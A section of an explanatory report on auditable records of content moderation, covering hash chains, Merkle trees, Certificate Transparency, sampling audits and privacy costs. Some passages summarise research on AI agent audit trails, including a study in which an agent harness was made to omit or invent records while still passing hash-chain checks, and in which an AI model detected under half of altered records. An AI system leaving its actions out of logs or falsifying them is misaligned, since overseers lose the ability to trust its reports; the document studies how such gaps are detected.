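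This is a small test. Brandes wrote the questions, a language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades, so nobody independent has confirmed them. Twenty-three of the statements date from a single day. Each platform contributed one statement, so a news site counts as much as Reddit. The authors may also have received fuller explanations than the public copies contain. The result on question 5 is still fairly credible because Brandes had predicted in writing that most statements would answer it in full, and larger studies have found the same stock sentences in millions of records.

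### What software can check

"VIDE" got through because the software checked only that the field wasn't blank. Brandes separates four properties of a record that are easy to confuse:

- Conformance means that the required fields are there, aren't empty and don't contradict each other. Software can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. Somebody has to read them to find out.
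- Fidelity means that the answers are true. Nobody can establish this from the record alone.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

Brandes tested the first three on invented records in a format of his own. The format's basic validation accepted a record that left blank all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions. Stricter checks rejected that record but accepted one that described a divided vote as unanimous. Only a comparison with the voting system's own log would have exposed the false entry.

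Brandes asks for adequacy and fidelity but not for a correct decision, because a detailed and accurate record of a wrong decision lets someone find the mistake. In another invented case, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after the trial began. The record listed both dates, so a careful reader could see that the rule didn't apply.

### How a log exposes later changes

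Suppose the platform learns in June that it wrongly removed the recall comment, and an employee changes the entry for 14 May to read "spam". The platform may not be able to stop its staff from doing this, but it can make the change detectable. The basic tool is the hash, the short code that signed provenance data also relies on. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

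The simplest design is a chain in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an employee edits an earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. The employee could recompute every later hash, but that would change the newest hash, and an outsider who had saved the original newest hash could prove that someone had rewritten the log.

A chain is slow to search. To confirm that one entry belongs to it, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry onwards. The eight social networks filed about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, so that could mean hundreds of millions of steps. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this. With four entries it looks like this:

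```
            root
          /      \
        P          Q
      /   \      /   \
     A     B    C     D
```

1. The platform hashes each entry, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get P, and C and D together to get Q.
3. It hashes P and Q together to get the root, then signs and publishes the root.

If the recall decision is the third entry, its author can compute C from her own copy of the entry. The platform then sends her only D and P. She hashes C with D to get Q, hashes P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. This is called an inclusion proof. If the entry in the log differed from her copy, the platform could not find values for D and P that produce the published root.

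Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 630 million is less than 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), a proof for a log of 630 million entries needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The tree also makes it easy to show that the log has only grown. Suppose someone saved the root when there were four entries, and there are now eight. The platform sends the single hash that covers the four new entries. Hashing the old root together with that hash should give the new root, but won't if anyone has changed an old entry.

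### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by a company known as a certification authority. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which several organisations keep public logs of certificates.

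*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the tree and the proofs described above. The certification authority Let's Encrypt has run logs under the original 2013 specification and under a newer design with the same kind of tree (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from at least two logs to include it, which gives certificate authorities a reason to use the logs. Programs called monitors download every new entry, check that the entries produce the published root, and look for certificates that a site's owner didn't request. Someone also has to compare the roots that different people receive, because a dishonest log could show auditors one tree and everyone else another. Laurie and colleagues leave this comparison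 to other work. A platform could reduce the risk by publishing one root a day in a place it doesn't control.

Someone also has to check the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service owned by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All of them were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until it received reports in September 2025. Cloudflare's monitoring service warns customers about unauthorized certificates, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. A log of removed comments would need similar monitoring, for example to raise an alarm when removals of health comments jump in one evening.

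The EU database could also adopt the rule that old entries never change. The European Commission runs consistency checks on the database and announces those that might affect its contents. In a tamper-evident log, the Commission would add each correction as a new entry, so a researcher could see what the record had contained before.

The role of browsers is harder to copy. They can reject a certificate that isn't logged, but a platform can remove a comment without logging the removal. A platform could instead give authors a signed receipt when it publishes a comment. If the comment later vanished, and the platform could show neither a removal entry nor the author's request to delete it, the receipt would prove that the log was incomplete.

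### A sealed log can still leave things out

Without such a receipt, nobody can tell from a log whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for companies that make claims about their AI agents, and the argument also applies to moderation. Suppose a platform claims that it logged every comment its software removed on 14 May. In one case, the software removed 100 comments and the platform logged them all. In another, it removed 101 and the platform left one out. The log is the same in both cases, including its hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both, even though the claim is true only in the first.

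Signing the log and depositing a copy of the root with an outsider protect only what the platform chose to write, so neither reveals an entry that was left out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented company whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server, which another team runs, recorded four.

An outsider checking an audit trail can reach one of three verdicts on a platform's claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim is contradicted if the outsider can document even one removal that is missing from the log. It is supported only if the evidence would have revealed any missing removal. The platform must also specify four things in advance: the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and how the verdict will follow from them. "We tell users when we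 remove their content" is too loose to check. "Between 1 and 31 May, every author in the EU whose comment our software removed under version 12 of the medical rule received a statement the same day" is specific enough, if the platform also names the records.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of sealed logs on AI agents. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. The researchers made one harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Without any tampering, another popular harness rejected some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

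Careful reading was a poor substitute for comparing a record with a separate log. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each and showed them to readers along with clean ones. The AI model that was best at telling the two apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. In a separate set of runs, the researchers kept a second log outside the harness and compared it with the original record. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

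A moderation system also needs a second party to log its removals. The team that runs the platform's storage could log every deletion independently of the team that runs the classifier. This would catch accidents and rogue employees, but because both teams work for the company, only an outsider can catch the company deliberately underreporting its removals.

### Finding gaps from outside

An auditor can watch comments disappear and then ask the platform for the matching entries. Suppose the platform has left out a share q of its removals, and the auditor observes n removals at random. Each one is in the log with probability 1 − q, so:

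chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of removals are missing from the audit trail and the auditor observes 300 removals, her chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the same chance, she needs 29 observations if 10% are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are missing. These numbers are practically the same whether the platform removes a million comments or a billion. A gap as wide as the one between YouTube's report and its filings would turn up within the first few observations, unless most of the actions involved were against spam.

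The log and the sample work best together. The auditor sends the platform the addresses of the 300 comments and asks for an inclusion proof for each. The platform published its roots before it knew which comments she was watching, so the dates would show if it added missing entries afterwards.

The test would also work on today's EU database if platforms gave the auditor links to their statements for the 300 removals. The European Commission's example of a filed statement includes a permanent web link. The auditor would have to allow for late filing, since X typically took a month to file. If she used the database's research interface, she would also have to finish within six months, because the interface only reaches back that far, according to the European Commission's *Explore Data Overview*.

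Getting 300 random observations is the hard part. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* addresses an easier version of the problem, in which customers want to know whether a cloud storage company they don't fully trust still has their data. They can test a random selection because they know what they stored. An auditor of removals has no list of the original content, but she can save new comments every few minutes and return later to see which have gone. If the platform removes one comment in 200, she has to follow 60,000 to see about 300 removals, and then ask commenters which ones they deleted themselves. She can't see comments that software blocks before publication, so for those she needs volunteers who pass on their notices or report that they received none, and volunteers are not a random sample.

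Random sampling can also miss gaps in one subject. If the platform leaves every removal of a health comment out of its audit trail, and these make up one removal in a thousand, a random sample of 300 removals has only a 26% chance of including one. An auditor who suspects this should watch only comments about health.

In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose starting from the platform's internal data rather than from outside observations. Regulators or approved researchers would request the moderated posts under Article 40 of the DSA, use AI to classify them, and reconstruct the statement that the platform should have filed for each one. Comparing these with the statements it did file would expose missing filings and wrong categories on a scale that outside observers can't match. But the platform supplies the posts, so a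 removal that it left out of both the posts and the filed statements would stay hidden. A few hundred outside observations would be an easy way to check that data.

### What records cost

A log of removed comments contains personal data, including accusations that may be false. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent believed that privacy law required "endless retention" of business records, although a principle of that law is to keep personal data only as long as necessary.

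A platform can't delete a comment stored in a log that never changes. It can instead store the text elsewhere and log only a hash of it, so that it can delete the text and keep the entry. The platform should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could guess a short comment, hash the guess and compare. It should give that number to the author in her notice and delete its own copy along with the text. She could then still prove what she had written, but nobody without the number could use the hash to check a guess.

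Deletion also limits what auditors can find out. Chappidi and colleagues cite a police face recognition system that deleted images of people it didn't recognise, which protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated people fairly. It seems reasonable to store most comments for as long as their authors can complain, which is at least six months, and to keep any comment longer if an auditor has selected it or its author has appealed.

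Some removed material is dangerous to keep. An auditor has to see a threat or a video of an attack to judge whether a platform was right to remove it, but every stored copy can leak, and reviewing the material can harm the people who do it. The platform can encrypt these copies and log who opens them. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in many countries, so ordinary auditors would have to rely on a hash and the reference number of the report to the police.

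Storage is a smaller problem. At 21 million statements a day, the hashes would take about 0.7 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 with the upper levels of the tree. The database's files were already growing by 5 to 10 gigabytes a day in October 2024, according to the European Commission's *Welcome to dsa-tdb's documentation!*, the manual for its analysis software. Serving a log to the public costs more. Aas puts the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly seven figures, mainly because the older design keeps everything in large databases. The newer design stores the tree in fixed files that ordinary web servers can deliver cheaply.

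Records also change how people work. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 people reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded it. One described colleagues who made "mass changes" to information to meet their targets, then undid the changes after the audit. The researchers recruited their participants online, most had no more than five years' experience, and the survey wasn't about content moderation, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

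A tamper-evident log would expose mass changes that are later reversed, because it would record both the edits and their reversal. It wouldn't stop a moderator from choosing a convenient category or leaving a comment open on screen for two minutes to look thorough. Chappidi and colleagues list similar tactics, such as categorising events favourably, as possibilities rather than survey results. Forty-seven respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a reason to make the records look better. Platforms that want accurate records should keep the audit log out of performance reviews.

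### A full record of the recall decision

The platform could answer all ten questions about the recall comment as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Our software classified this comment as medical misinformation. No user reported it. |
| 2. Why it needed a decision | The rule depends on current official guidance, which can change within a day. |
| 3. Material | The comment's text and the title of the video |
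| 4. Decider | Classifier version 8.3, with no person involved. The health policy team is responsible for the rule. |
| 5. Rule and how it applied | Medical misinformation, version 12. Score 0.97, cut-off 0.95. Without "because of contamination", the score is 0.41. |
| 6. Result | Removal in every country from 14 May 2026, 19:42 (UTC+2), with no end date |
| 7. What it doesn't establish | That the claim is false or illegal, or that the author meant to mislead anyone |
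| 8. What it depends on | No relevant official guidance since 2 May, the date of the newest guidance in the classifier's training data |
| 9. Re-deriving it | Possible. Run version 8.3 on the stored text. |
| 10. Challenge | The author can send us an official source or any other reason until 14 November, or go to a dispute body or a court. |
| Settings | Cut-off 0.95 since 3 March, with the names of the two employees who approved it |
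| Place in the log | Entry number, hash of the text with its random number, and link to the public statement |

Line 8 would help a reviewer most, because it leads her to the news of the past twelve days. It is true and software can fill it in, though Brandes would probably mark it as generic because it would be the same for every health removal that week. If an employee had lowered the cut-off for comments that name the drug, the settings line would show a change on 13 May with that person's name beside it.

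The author can check the text and the time. Only someone with access to the classifier can check the score, and only someone with access to the platform's internal systems can check the history of the cut-off. An auditor should therefore rerun a sample of decisions rather than rely on the entries.

If the author appeals, the platform should add a new entry with the outcome and leave the old one unchanged. The new entry can show when a reviewer opened the comment and which button she pressed, but not whether she understood the comment. Zhao and colleagues note the same limit for people who approve an agent's actions.

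### Extra fields for an AI edit

If the platform had softened the comment instead of removing it, the record would need four more fields:

- The text before the edit, in full, including the batch number.
- The text after the edit, exactly as readers saw it.
- The name and version of the model, because companies update models often and a newer one may behave differently.
- The instruction that the model received, such as "Soften health claims that we have not confirmed".

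The instruction matters most for finding the cause. The model is at fault if it dropped the batch number despite an instruction to keep all facts, but if the instruction was to remove details that might alarm people, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction.

An auditor usually can't reproduce an edit exactly, because language models choose their words partly at random. But if a model deleted the batch number from a comment warning about a product recall, she can run the same model on the same comment 100 times and count how often the number disappears. If it disappears 90 times, the platform has probably damaged other recall warnings in the same way.

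The record should also identify who or what decided to publish the edited text. Brandes treats a model's output as evidence and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. Otherwise, a platform could blame the model for text that the platform published automatically under its own rule.

The record of an AI edit, or of a weakened answer, has to list every adjustment the company made to the model for that request, because an adjustment can leave the wording of the instruction unchanged. Anthropic's original plan for Claude Fable 5, for example, included steering the model's internal calculations.
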